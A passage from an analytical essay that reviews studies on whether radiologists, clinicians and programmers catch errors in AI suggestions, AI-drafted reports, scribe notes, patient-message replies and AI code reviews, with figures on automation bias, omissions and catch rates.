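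The benefits of AI could easily be larger than the losses. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers found between screening rounds, which would include many missed tumours, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without). MASAI used its own software and reading procedure, so its gain can't be compared directly with the invented loss of 0.3. But the trial is strong evidence that radiologists can miss some cancers because of an AI while the programme as a whole finds more.

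Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports a study by Iris Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which the few cancers that an AI missed were mostly small and had not spread microscopically to the lymph nodes. The researchers conclude that radiologists can probably trust low-risk results without harming patients who have a mammogram every year. The yearly interval matters because women in Britain usually wait three years for their next mammogram, which gives a small tumour much longer to grow. And in the study by Taib and colleagues, readers working alone could find most of the cancers that the AI missed.

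### Wrong categories with and without heatmaps

Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, and his colleagues came closer to measuring wrong reversals in an experiment published in *European Radiology* in 2026. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. The first reading was without AI, the second with an AI's recommended category, and the third with the recommendation plus a heatmap highlighting the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category, making them wrong but plausible.

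For half of these altered cases, the radiologists saw the recommendation before deciding. For the other half, they decided first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their decision. The study calls an error in the first situation automation bias and an error in the second anchoring.

| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown first, radiologist followed the wrong category | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
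| AI shown second, radiologist revised towards the wrong category | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The first row includes some cases in which the radiologist would have chosen the wrong category even without the AI, because neighbouring categories are easy to confuse. The second row shows the AI's influence more clearly, because the radiologist had already chosen a better answer in those cases.

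Without heatmaps, the two least experienced radiologists followed the wrong recommendation in 25 of the 60 cases where they saw it first (41.7%), and the two most experienced did so in 18 of 60 (30.0%). With only two people in each group, one unusually trusting or stubborn radiologist could account for much of the gap. Dratsch and colleagues also found that very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than the others, though they still sometimes followed it.

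The heatmaps seem to have halved the errors, but this result calls for caution because the heatmap session always came last. By then the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice and had spent a session with an AI that was wrong 30% of the time, so they may have become warier of it.

The other is that the errors were artificial. The researchers changed the recommendation, but the heatmap presumably still reflected the AI's original reading. A radiologist might then see a recommendation of "suspicious" beside a heatmap that highlighted little, and notice the mismatch. When an AI makes a genuine mistake, the heatmap will probably highlight whatever misled it, and so match the recommendation. Heatmaps could therefore help much less with real errors than they did here.

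In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns trainees that a heatmap shows where the AI found something but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing. In a study of language models in chest imaging, better written explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but also more likely to accept wrong ones, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*.

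### Editing a draft report

In all of these experiments, the radiologist judged an image with the AI's opinion beside it rather than editing a draft. A finding missing from a draft report is comparable to a cancer the AI did not mark, and such omissions are common. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a September 2026 review, cites a large study in which readers rated chest X-ray reports. The readers recorded a missed finding in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports. False findings were less frequent in both types of report.

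In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one fully qualified radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest CT scans. For half of the scans, each reader edited a standard template that described every organ as normal. For the other half, they edited a draft that GPT-4 had assembled from the original report. The researchers had used GPT-4 to plant one to three errors in half of these drafts, including false and missing findings. An independent radiologist checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors.

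The drafts cut the median reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds. Signed reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with the drafts and 0.38 with the template, a difference that was not statistically significant. Acosta and colleagues suggest that drafts can save time "without compromising diagnostic accuracy", but acknowledge that the study was small.

The study was far too small to support that suggestion. The averages amount to about eight errors in 30 reports with drafts and 11 in 29 reports with the template. A rough calculation that treats the errors as independent shows that these counts are compatible with anything from 70% fewer errors with drafts to 75% more. If drafts had doubled the number of serious errors, a study this small would have had only about an even chance of detecting the increase.

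The paper also gives no catch rate, because it doesn't report how many planted errors survived. If the faulty drafts were spread evenly, the readers edited about 15 of them and so faced at least 15 planted errors. Only about eight serious errors of any kind remained in all the reports that began as drafts. So the readers either corrected at least half of the planted errors or left some that the checker considered too minor to count.

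Two features of the design affect how far the result applies elsewhere. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, true or false. This would have helped readers notice invented findings but not missing ones, which leave no text to highlight. The study also compared AI drafts with templates that describe every organ as normal. Such a template is itself a kind of draft, and a radiologist who overlooks a tumour while using one signs a false statement that there is no tumour. A comparison with dictation from scratch might give a different result. Four of the paper's seven contributors also work part-time for a company that develops radiology AI, and one of them co-founded it.

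### Good drafts that radiologists made worse

Editors can also make a draft worse. In Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, six trainee radiologists and two medical students reported on 35 chest X-rays from intensive care, first in their own words, then with an empty checklist of findings, and finally with a checklist an AI had filled in. The researchers scored how well the reports agreed with the majority view of six expert radiologists using kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

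The readers scored 0.58 when they wrote in their own words, 0.60 with the empty checklist and 0.71 when they edited the AI's draft. The AI alone scored 0.81. On average, the readers' edits moved the drafts further from the experts' view, so they would have scored higher by leaving every draft unchanged. They seem to have overruled the AI too often. Khoobi and colleagues had told them that it was a work in progress and could make mistakes, and six of the eight readers reported low trust in it.

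This result doesn't mean radiologists should approve AI drafts without checking them. The AI had learned from reports written at the same hospital, and the experts graded the X-rays on the same checklist, so the AI may have learned how that hospital tends to distinguish "mild" from "moderate". Changing one to the other lowers the score but may make no difference to the patient.

More worryingly, eye tracking in this study showed that with either checklist, readers concentrated on the areas it covered and paid less attention to the tops of the lungs and to everything outside the heart and lungs. The less experienced readers looked at the X-ray itself for an average of 28 seconds when they wrote in their own words, 17 with the empty checklist and 9 with the AI's draft. The more experienced readers looked for 6 to 8 seconds in all three conditions. Practice may explain part of the decline among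 the less experienced readers, because they saw the same 35 images in every session and always went through the conditions in the same order. Much of the decline also occurred with the empty checklist, which involved no AI.

The checklist had no entry for a collapsed lung or a broken bone, and the study scored only the findings on the list. The improvement from 0.60 to 0.71 therefore doesn't measure whether readers overlooked anything else. A draft can narrow the search in the same way if it covers only the findings its designers thought of.

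Editing AI drafts can also help radiologists detect abnormalities. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes a 2025 study by Hong and colleagues, in which five radiologists reported on 758 chest X-rays without AI and then with drafts from a model called AIRead. Reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds per image. Sensitivity rose from 77.7% to 87.4% for abnormalities of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and from 84.3% to 90.8% for widening of the mediastinum, the space between the lungs. One radiologist, who remained sceptical of the drafts, became slower.

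These gains are useful, but they are totals, so they could hide cases where a radiologist left out an abnormality because the draft did and would have reported it without the draft. AIRead also worked from a single X-ray, according to an editorial cited in AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*. Such a draft won't refer to earlier images, so a radiologist has to remember to open last year's X-ray to report that a shadow has grown since then.

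### Drafts in clinical use

Few studies have followed radiologists as they edit AI drafts for real patients. HealthDay's *Generative AI Model for Draft Radiological Reporting Improves Documentation Efficiency* describes one that did, in which average interpretation time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds with drafts. Radiologists who reviewed 800 of the imaging studies found no difference in clinical accuracy between reports written with and without drafts.

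This is better evidence than the three-reader pilot, but serious errors are uncommon, so it still can't rule out a moderate increase in them. If 3% of reports contained a serious error, and half of the 800 had started as drafts, each half would have had about 12 for the reviewers to find. As in the pilot, they could easily have missed a doubling.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, ran a trial in three Chinese hospitals with Janus-Pro-CXR, a small model they had adapted from one by DeepSeek. They randomly assigned six junior radiologists to work with or without its drafts. For each of 297 patients, one radiologist from each group independently reported on the same chest X-ray. Five experienced radiologists rated the quality of the reports, giving an average of 4.37 out of 5 to those written with drafts and 4.11 to those written without. The drafts also cut the time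 per report from 147 to 119 seconds.

Radiologists who started from drafts also diagnosed pneumonia more often, in 55.2% of cases compared with 36.4% for those without drafts. Since both groups saw the same patients, the drafts apparently led to pneumonia diagnoses in more than 50 additional people. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts made junior radiologists more confident, and describe how "possible bilateral bronchitis" became "bilateral bronchitis".

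Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of those patients had pneumonia. The trial's main outcomes were quality ratings and reading time, and neither was based on confirmed diagnoses. If most of the additional diagnoses were right, the junior radiologists had been missing a lot of pneumonia on their own. If many were wrong, the drafts caused errors they would not have made alone, and the more definite wording made those errors look more reliable.

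In this trial, a senior radiologist reviewed and revised the reports before release. Bai and colleagues expect senior radiologists to make fewer changes and work faster when drafts are clearer. But senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals already review more than 100 reports a day on average, according to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, an evaluation of AI proofreading for finished reports. In a related experiment by Hong and colleagues, described in Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, radiologists accepted a larger share of drafts unchanged as the study went on. A senior radiologist with 100 reports to review might well look again at an X-ray if the report says "possible bronchitis", but has less reason to open the image if the junior colleague has already deleted "possible".

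## What do clinicians miss in AI-written notes and messages?

A doctor who doubts an AI-written note may have only her memory of the consultation to check it against, whereas a radiologist who doubts a draft report can look at the image again. Some AI scribes keep a transcript, but reading it takes up the time the scribe was meant to save.

Nobody has a good estimate of how often clinicians catch errors in notes drafted by ambient scribes. Some researchers have counted the errors in drafts, and others the changes that clinicians make, but hardly any have checked which errors those changes removed. The evidence on replies to patients' messages is more direct. In an experiment with cancer doctors, the edited replies had much the same content as the AI's drafts, and doctors were less likely to tell patients to come in when they edited a draft than when they wrote the reply alone.

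### Errors in the drafts

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed count of errors by AI scribes. In June and August 2026, the researchers ran 142 consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. Fifty-seven of the consultations were recordings of British doctors with actors, and 45 came from a published set of American consultations. The researchers wrote the other 40, and filled 30 of those with details that scribes tend to get wrong.

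AI models counted the errors. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, usually for one particular kind of error, and proposed 13,678 candidates. It judged 5,898 of these important enough to examine further. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each checked these against the full transcript, with instructions to reject any they could defensibly reject, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 verified candidates, which came from 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). Several searches often found the same mistake, and the researchers' estimates of the number of distinct errors range from about 265 to 529.

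Many of these errors could matter to a patient. One scribe recorded half the dose of paracetamol the doctor specified. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note listed an allergy to aspirin, which could lead a hospital to withhold the drug during a heart attack. Two of the three scribes described physical examinations even though the consultations were by telephone. Another note recorded a heart tracing as done when the patient still had to book it.

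Some of the errors would be rarer in a clinic. The scribes had no access to a patient record, and they often made up a name or sex that the conversation didn't establish. Without the invented identities and invented dates, the share of notes with a verified error falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. But the overall figure also includes twice as many notes from the scribe with the fewest errors. That scribe had errors in 21.3% of its notes, while the other two had them in 40.4% and 42.3%. (This isn't a fair ranking, because one scribe received transcripts and the others had to listen to audio.)

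### Between 28% and 97% of notes

Fox and colleagues then tested how much their result depended on how they had counted. They asked Claude Opus 5 to judge the same candidates for a sample of 115 notes under a more lenient instruction to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record.

| Who judged the candidates | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
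|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Every row uses the same notes and candidates. The share of faulty notes rose from 28% to 97% when only the instruction changed, and it doubled when only the model changed.

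Two clinicians also checked a selection of the findings. They upheld 32 of the 33 verified errors they saw, which suggests that the strict count contains few false positives. But they also accepted all 13 rejected candidates that the researchers had mixed in. Either the strict count leaves out many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a supposed error. Fox and colleagues say they can't tell which. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine, and their agreement with each other was only fair.

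A catch rate for notes would therefore depend heavily on which errors are counted. Suppose a doctor corrects every wrong dose but leaves every misplaced sentence under the wrong heading. She would score very well on the strict count, which mostly ignores misplaced text, and much worse on the lenient one.

### Missing content in a fluent note

Missing content made up 23.1% of the verified errors in the census, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits with human reviewers. The products and consultations differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the method. The models confirmed 24.6% of suspected inventions but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. An invented fact is fairly easy to confirm because the transcript doesn't contain it. To confirm an omission, a reviewer has to decide that the fact belonged in the note and check that it isn't in another section. The researchers examined 40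 rejected omissions and found that the models had rejected ten of them because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

A doctor who is about to sign a note has the same problem and much less time, and the note usually reads smoothly despite the gap. One of the three scribes repeatedly left out the diagnosis. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included only the advice that followed, not the diagnosis. That doctor may well fill in the diagnosis from memory without noticing that it is missing, but the next doctor to open the record won't have that memory to rely on.

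Missing negatives are even harder to catch. A note that doesn't mention chest pain looks the same whether the patient denied having any, the doctor never asked, or the scribe left out the answer.

Fluent writing can also hide wrong content. One scribe wrote that a patient's symptoms affected sleep. Nobody had mentioned this, but it is true of many patients and would not look odd to a tired reader. Fox and colleagues think such errors are easy to miss, but they call this an inference because their study had no doctors signing the notes.

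### What physicians found in their own drafts

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a pilot in which Sandra Taylor and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, asked physicians to rate AI-drafted notes of their own consultations. The 31 physicians, who had volunteered to try an AI scribe in July and August 2024, rated 356 drafts.

Physicians reported missing content in 18.0% of the drafts and invented content in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe misreported something from the conversation or attributed it to the wrong person. Some drafts had more than one kind of error. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if it stayed in the note. One draft said a patient had diabetes when she didn't, and another told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin.

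These physicians had an advantage over any outside auditor because they had been in the room. They also answered a survey question about whether the draft left out anything they would have included. An ordinary sign-off screen doesn't include that question, so they may have found more missing content than usual. But they could report only what they noticed, and a quarter of the ratings came more than 21 hours after the consultation, so the true number of errors was probably higher.

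The census found missing content in 15.4% of notes, close to the physicians' 18.0%. The similarity slightly supports both figures, but a more lenient instruction to the models could easily have widened the gap.

Physicians reported similar errors after longer use. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed 428 responses from 279 physicians, some of whom described invented diagnoses, examination findings and medication recommendations. A few said the notes needed very little editing, while others found the editing a burden. This disagreement is hard to interpret because the physicians used different products and worked in different ways, and those who edited little may have had better drafts or lower standards.

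### What clinicians change, and why

Clinicians do correct the substance of drafts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, a study from the University of California, Irvine, compared drafts with signed versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians and sorted 713 edited passages by subject. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Changes of terminology (11.6%) and of tone or certainty (7.2%) were less common.

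Clinicians also added text, and 556 of the 1,804 individual changes were insertions. But the researchers didn't compare the notes with recordings, so they can't tell whether a doctor who changes "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy" is restoring a detail that the scribe dropped or adding one that she never said aloud. The sample also contained only edited notes, so it provides no evidence about errors in notes that clinicians left alone.

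In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, the same group (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 30 people at the hospital who used a scribe made by Abridge about why they edited its notes. Twenty-six said they edited to make notes more professional or quicker to read. Twenty-five mentioned detail that their specialty needs, and 25 mentioned billing or legal protection. Only 17 talked about correcting factual mistakes, such as a note that recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's. Much of the editing therefore seems to have little to do with errors, although the interviews covered several topics, so a clinician who didn't bring up accuracy may still care about it.

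Some edits are hard to classify as one or the other. Several clinicians said that scribes turned their tentative conclusions into firm ones, much as the junior radiologists in China did when they deleted "possible" from a report. One clinician put "likely" back because other causes remained possible, which makes the note more accurate. Another had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" to protect themselves in case the diagnosis changed.

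Clinicians can learn what a particular scribe leaves out and check for it. In the interviews, several said they routinely added symptoms that the patient had denied having, because the scribe tended to omit these. But most of those interviewed had used the scribe in more than 50 consultations, and a new user wouldn't have this knowledge.

### Why the amount of editing is not a catch rate

Physicians change a median of 9% of the words in AI notes and sign nearly one note in seven without editing it, according to *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026), a commentary in Medical Economics. Bala, an analyst who writes for a medical billing company, takes this as a sign that physicians stop looking closely when an AI scribe is usually right.

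Both figures come from the vendor's data on the Davis pilot and cover only 960 of its 7,545 notes because of technical problems. Bala cites them alongside the finding that 94.7% of the 356 drafts physicians rated had no serious error. Taylor and colleagues did not report how many of the 143 unedited notes contained errors. If serious errors were as common in those notes as in the rated drafts, about eight of them had one, but the number could also be zero.

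A comparison between specialties in the same pilot suggests that the amount of editing has little to do with errors. Ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34.4% of the words, about four times the 8.3% that family doctors changed. Yet physician raters gave perfect scores to at least three quarters of the ear, nose and throat drafts, a better result than the family doctors' drafts received. The pilot included only three ear, nose and throat doctors, so the difference in editing could reflect personal taste. Taste is a good reason to rewrite a note, but the vendor's percentage doesn't distinguish those changes from corrections.

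Across all specialties, physicians edited about 85% of notes but gave about two thirds of the rated drafts a perfect score. The two samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but physicians must have edited many notes in which they found no error worth reporting.

The measure also counts every word equally. A doctor who corrects "50 mg" to "5 mg" in a 400-word note changes 0.25% of it. A colleague who rewrites the patient's history in her own style might change 30% and leave the wrong dose in. Editing data collected over months may still help spot a doctor whose habits change suddenly.

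### How much clinicians say they check

Few surveys ask clinicians how thoroughly they read AI output. One exception is *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Fifty-six of them used generative AI for documentation at least once a week. Most used ChatGPT, rather than an ambient scribe, to write referral letters and discharge summaries.

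The 56 regular users said they checked an average of 70.3% of the outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Thirty-six had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient. Nearly three quarters worried about factual errors, so ignorance of the risk doesn't fully explain the incomplete checking.

The 70.3% is a share of documents checked in full, not of errors caught. A doctor can read every line of a discharge summary without noticing that a drug is missing, and can also catch a glaring mistake while skimming. The figure is a self-estimate too, and people tend to overestimate how conscientious they are, so the real share may be lower.

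Users who trusted the AI more said they checked less of its output. The correlation was moderate (−0.31, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Trust may make people careless, but people who rarely check may also keep trusting the AI because they rarely find its errors.

### Errors left in signed notes

None of the studies above combines a record of the consultation with both the draft and the signed note. Fox and colleagues had transcripts and drafts, but no doctor edited or signed the notes. The Irvine researchers had drafts and signed notes but didn't check either against a recording. Taylor and colleagues had physicians' judgements of the drafts, but for the signed notes they had only the percentage of words changed.

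Zhou and colleagues had all three for dictated notes, but transcriptionists had corrected the notes before the doctors saw them. The emergency-department study examined AI drafts after editing, but it tracked only one error, the invented splint. Fox and colleagues say the obvious next step is to study what reviewers catch. They also cite the US Government Accountability Office, which found few independent studies of how accurate AI note-taking tools are, even before anyone edits the notes.

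This gap is serious because plausible catch rates lead to very different results. If 5.3% of the 7,545 notes in the Davis pilot contained a serious error, about 400 notes needed correcting. A 90% catch rate would have left about 40 of them uncorrected in patients' records after two months, and a 50% catch rate would have left about 200. The published editing data don't rule out either rate.

Notes that doctors write themselves also contain errors. Fox and colleagues describe a vendor's own evaluation, in which reviewers found invented content in 31% of the AI scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same consultations. Stoiacovici and colleagues cite a blinded comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries, in which reviewers rated the AI's and the physicians' summaries as equally good overall but found more errors in the AI's, mainly because of missing content. Editors would have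 to correct the extra errors to make AI drafts as accurate as physicians' own writing, though the time saved may still make a scribe worthwhile.

### Edited replies that keep the draft's content

Many American patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and hospitals have begun to use AI to draft the replies. These exchanges are easier to study than consultations because the patient's message and the final reply are both in writing.

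*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with six radiation oncologists in Boston. In 2023 each doctor wrote replies to 26 messages from invented cancer patients, then edited GPT-4's draft replies to 26 others. The researchers didn't tell the doctors where the drafts came from.

The replies that doctors wrote alone averaged 34 words, compared with 169 for GPT-4's drafts and 160 for the drafts after doctors edited them. Two other physicians sorted the content of the replies into ten categories, such as education about the illness and instructions to come in. The content of the edited replies did not differ significantly from that of the drafts (*P* = 0.81), but it clearly differed from that of the replies doctors wrote alone.

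The drafts contained more patient education and self-care advice than the doctors' own replies, but were less likely to tell the patient to come in for an examination or to say what the doctor would do next. According to the study's preprint, *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (2023), the edited replies differed from the doctors' own in similar ways. The drop in advice to seek urgent care was less certain, since it was statistically significant in only one of the two sets of replies analysed.

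This looks a lot like doctors leaving out content they would have included if they had written from scratch. But each doctor answered different messages in the two rounds, so the experiment can't show that any doctor left out an instruction to come in that they would have given the same patient without a draft. No one assessed which patients needed to come in, so some of the instructions doctors wrote on their own may have been unnecessary. The extra education in the drafts may also have helped patients whom a busy doctor would have answered in two sentences.

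The evidence that the drafts influenced the doctors is clearer. When two doctors replied to the same message alone, they agreed poorly on what to include, with a kappa of 0.10. When two doctors edited the draft reply to the same message, the kappa was 0.52. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors had adopted the AI's assessment of the case instead of using the draft to phrase their own.

Uncritical trust in computers can't be the whole explanation, because in 48 of the 156 cases the doctor thought a human had written the draft. However, doctors edited more when they believed an AI had written it. Suspicion may have made them more careful, or the worst drafts may have sounded the most machine-like and also needed the most editing.

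The doctors also judged that 11 of the 156 drafts (7.1%) could cause severe harm if sent unedited and that one could cause death, mostly because the draft misjudged how urgent the problem was. According to the preprint, doctors edited drafts more heavily when they considered them more harmful. But Chen and colleagues don't report whether the edited versions were safe, and the harm ratings exclude any danger the doctors overlooked.

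### How much editing a reply would need

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth College (2026) started with replies that clinicians had already written, rather than having clinicians edit AI drafts. They calculated how much a clinician would have to add to an AI's draft, and delete from it, to arrive at the same content.

By this estimate, the best models would save clinicians about a quarter of the editing. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it saved about the same amount, 24%. Clinicians evidently differ so much in what they tell patients that even a good draft will rarely match the reply a given clinician had in mind, so the measure reflects these differences more than errors.

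Without special instructions or training, the smaller models in the study systematically asked about symptoms and medication less often than clinicians did. They asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts and medication in 5%, compared with 36% and 30% of clinicians' replies. They offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 34% of replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she felt constantly nauseous. The AI's draft suggested that getting used to the drug might take some changes in her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

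The university's article also says that physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would writing replies themselves. That may be true of long or poor drafts, but the study didn't measure time, and the article lists this as future work.

The doctors in Boston cut the average draft by nine words and kept most of its content. They didn't keep editing until the reply said what they would have said, although Seegmiller and colleagues assume that clinicians will. If doctors generally edit this lightly, they will spend less time on drafts than the Dartmouth estimate implies, but some of the time saved will come from leaving out questions they would have asked.

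Drafts that clinicians find easier to edit aren't necessarily safer. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system had produced them. On a four-point scale of expected editing effort, drafts from the hospital software company Epic averaged 2.38, while drafts from systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.46 and 1.41. The newer drafts also got much higher marks for quality, so they probably were better. But a clinician who doesn't notice that a draft fails to ask about pregnancy will also report that it needs little editing.

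## What do programmers miss when reviewing with AI or reviewing its code?

Most software teams have a second developer check a change before it goes into the program. The author submits the change as a pull request, which shows the lines to be added and removed. The reviewer comments on particular lines, asks for corrections, and then approves or rejects the change. Merging an approved change makes it part of the program.

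In the main experiment on code reviews drafted by AI and edited by developers, the developers found no more of the planted problems with a draft than without one, and they added little to what the draft contained. There is plenty of evidence on how quickly developers approve AI-written code, but very little on what share of its errors they catch.

### Editing a review that an AI drafted

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran the experiment with 29 developers, who had a median of ten years' programming experience. They planted 48 issues in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines. About 14 of the issues were bugs, and the rest were problems such as duplicated code or comments that didn't match the code. This is roughly the mix reviewers find in practice. The researchers avoided bugs that would crash a program because those would be too easy to find.

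The developers wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions: starting from scratch, editing a review by GPT-4, or editing a complete review that covered every planted issue. The researchers had written the complete reviews themselves and had GPT-4 rephrase them, but told the developers that an AI had produced them.

| | No draft | GPT-4's draft | Complete draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of issues in the draft | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
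| Average number kept from the draft | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Average number in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

The developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points on average, according to the paper, although the counts in the table suggest about 81%. The experiment can't show how well they would have rejected false points, because the complete drafts contained none and the researchers didn't plant any in GPT-4's.

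GPT-4's drafts covered 42% of the planted issues on average. The developers who edited them covered a median of 50%, so they seem to have found few of the issues GPT-4 had missed. If they had kept GPT-4's findings and spotted half of the remaining issues, as they did when working alone, their reviews would have covered about 71%. The issues GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too. But the developers with a draft also commented on fewer parts of the code, and mostly on the parts the draft had mentioned. The AI-filled checklist in the chest X-ray study narrowed readers' attention in a similar way.

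GPT-4 missed a serious bug in a program for converting numbers. The program used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers, so 255 would come out as 377 instead of FF.

The extra points in the longer reviews from the GPT-4 condition were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity on a scale of 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2 and GPT-4's additional points averaged 1.6, though the two raters agreed only modestly with each other. One of these additional points praised a method's logic and suggested adding comments to code that was already clear.

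The study was small, so GPT-4's drafts may have had some effect on how many planted issues developers found. By a rough calculation from the paper's statistical model, developers who would find 50% of the issues alone might find between 33% and 66% with a draft, which is still below 71%. Each developer also reviewed a different program in each condition, so the experiment can't be used to tell which issues a particular developer would have found without the draft.

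Even the complete drafts saved no time. Developers who had one spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, against 12 minutes for those who started without a draft. They had to check each point against the code, and they could not know the list was complete, so a careful reviewer would still have searched for more problems. The overall time differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings. Tufano and colleagues recommend using an AI review only after the developer has finished their own.

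### AI reviews since GPT-4

AI reviewers newer than GPT-4 still leave many defects for humans to find. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested them on known defects from real projects, and the best systems caught about a third. The defects were different from those used to test GPT-4 in 2024, so this result doesn't mean the newer systems are worse. The quality of an AI's comments could also easily mislead a human reviewer. In the same benchmark, Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78.0% of the time but detected only 8.1% of the known defects. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of how developers are adapting to AI review, puts important issues missed by the AI's comments first in its list of challenges.

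In everyday projects, developers seem much less willing to accept AI suggestions than Tufano's participants were. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those suggested by human reviewers. The defaults differed, though, because Tufano's participants had to delete a point to reject it, whereas developers could reject a suggested code change by ignoring it.

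By contrast, participants in one experiment usually agreed with an AI reviewer. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people real code changes, each with an AI's recommendation to accept or reject it. When the recommendation came with review comments, participants agreed with it 89% of the time. Agreement is only a problem when the AI is wrong, so this figure doesn't measure how many errors they let through.

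*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024, in which an AI turned reviewers' comments into patches, or corrections to the code. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw the patches, apparently because they felt responsible for checking them. The delay disappeared when Meta collapsed the patches on the reviewer's screen and left the code's author to deal with them.

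### Code that developers think an AI wrote

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested whether developers review code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years' experience, each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. Labels attributed some passages to CodeForgeAI, a fictitious chatbot, but human developers had written all of the code. Each passage was labelled for some participants but not for others, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from the quality of the code.

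An eye tracker measured how long participants looked at each passage and how far their eyes jumped between pauses. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. Participants looked at a six-line passage for an average of 15 seconds, and about 5 seconds longer when it had the label. For a more complex 25-line passage, the increase was 15 seconds, or 60%. The label made little difference to the simplest passages. It also had no clear effect on the length of the jumps, even though many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly.

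Khojah and colleagues conclude that developers spent more time without being more thorough. This may be too pessimistic, because they measured thoroughness by the length of eye movements. A developer who looks at a condition for another five seconds may be working out whether it is correct. They also cite an earlier study in which reviewers who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs.

The researchers planted faults in all four files but chose not to measure whether participants found them. The study therefore can't show whether the extra time helped, and it provides no catch rate for code with or without the label.

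In interviews, 20 of the participants said they had judged all the code by the same criteria. The other 12 had adjusted their criteria for the labelled code but disagreed on what to look for. A test manager expected the AI's logic to be sound and its style poor. Another developer worried that the AI would make logical errors that tests wouldn't detect.

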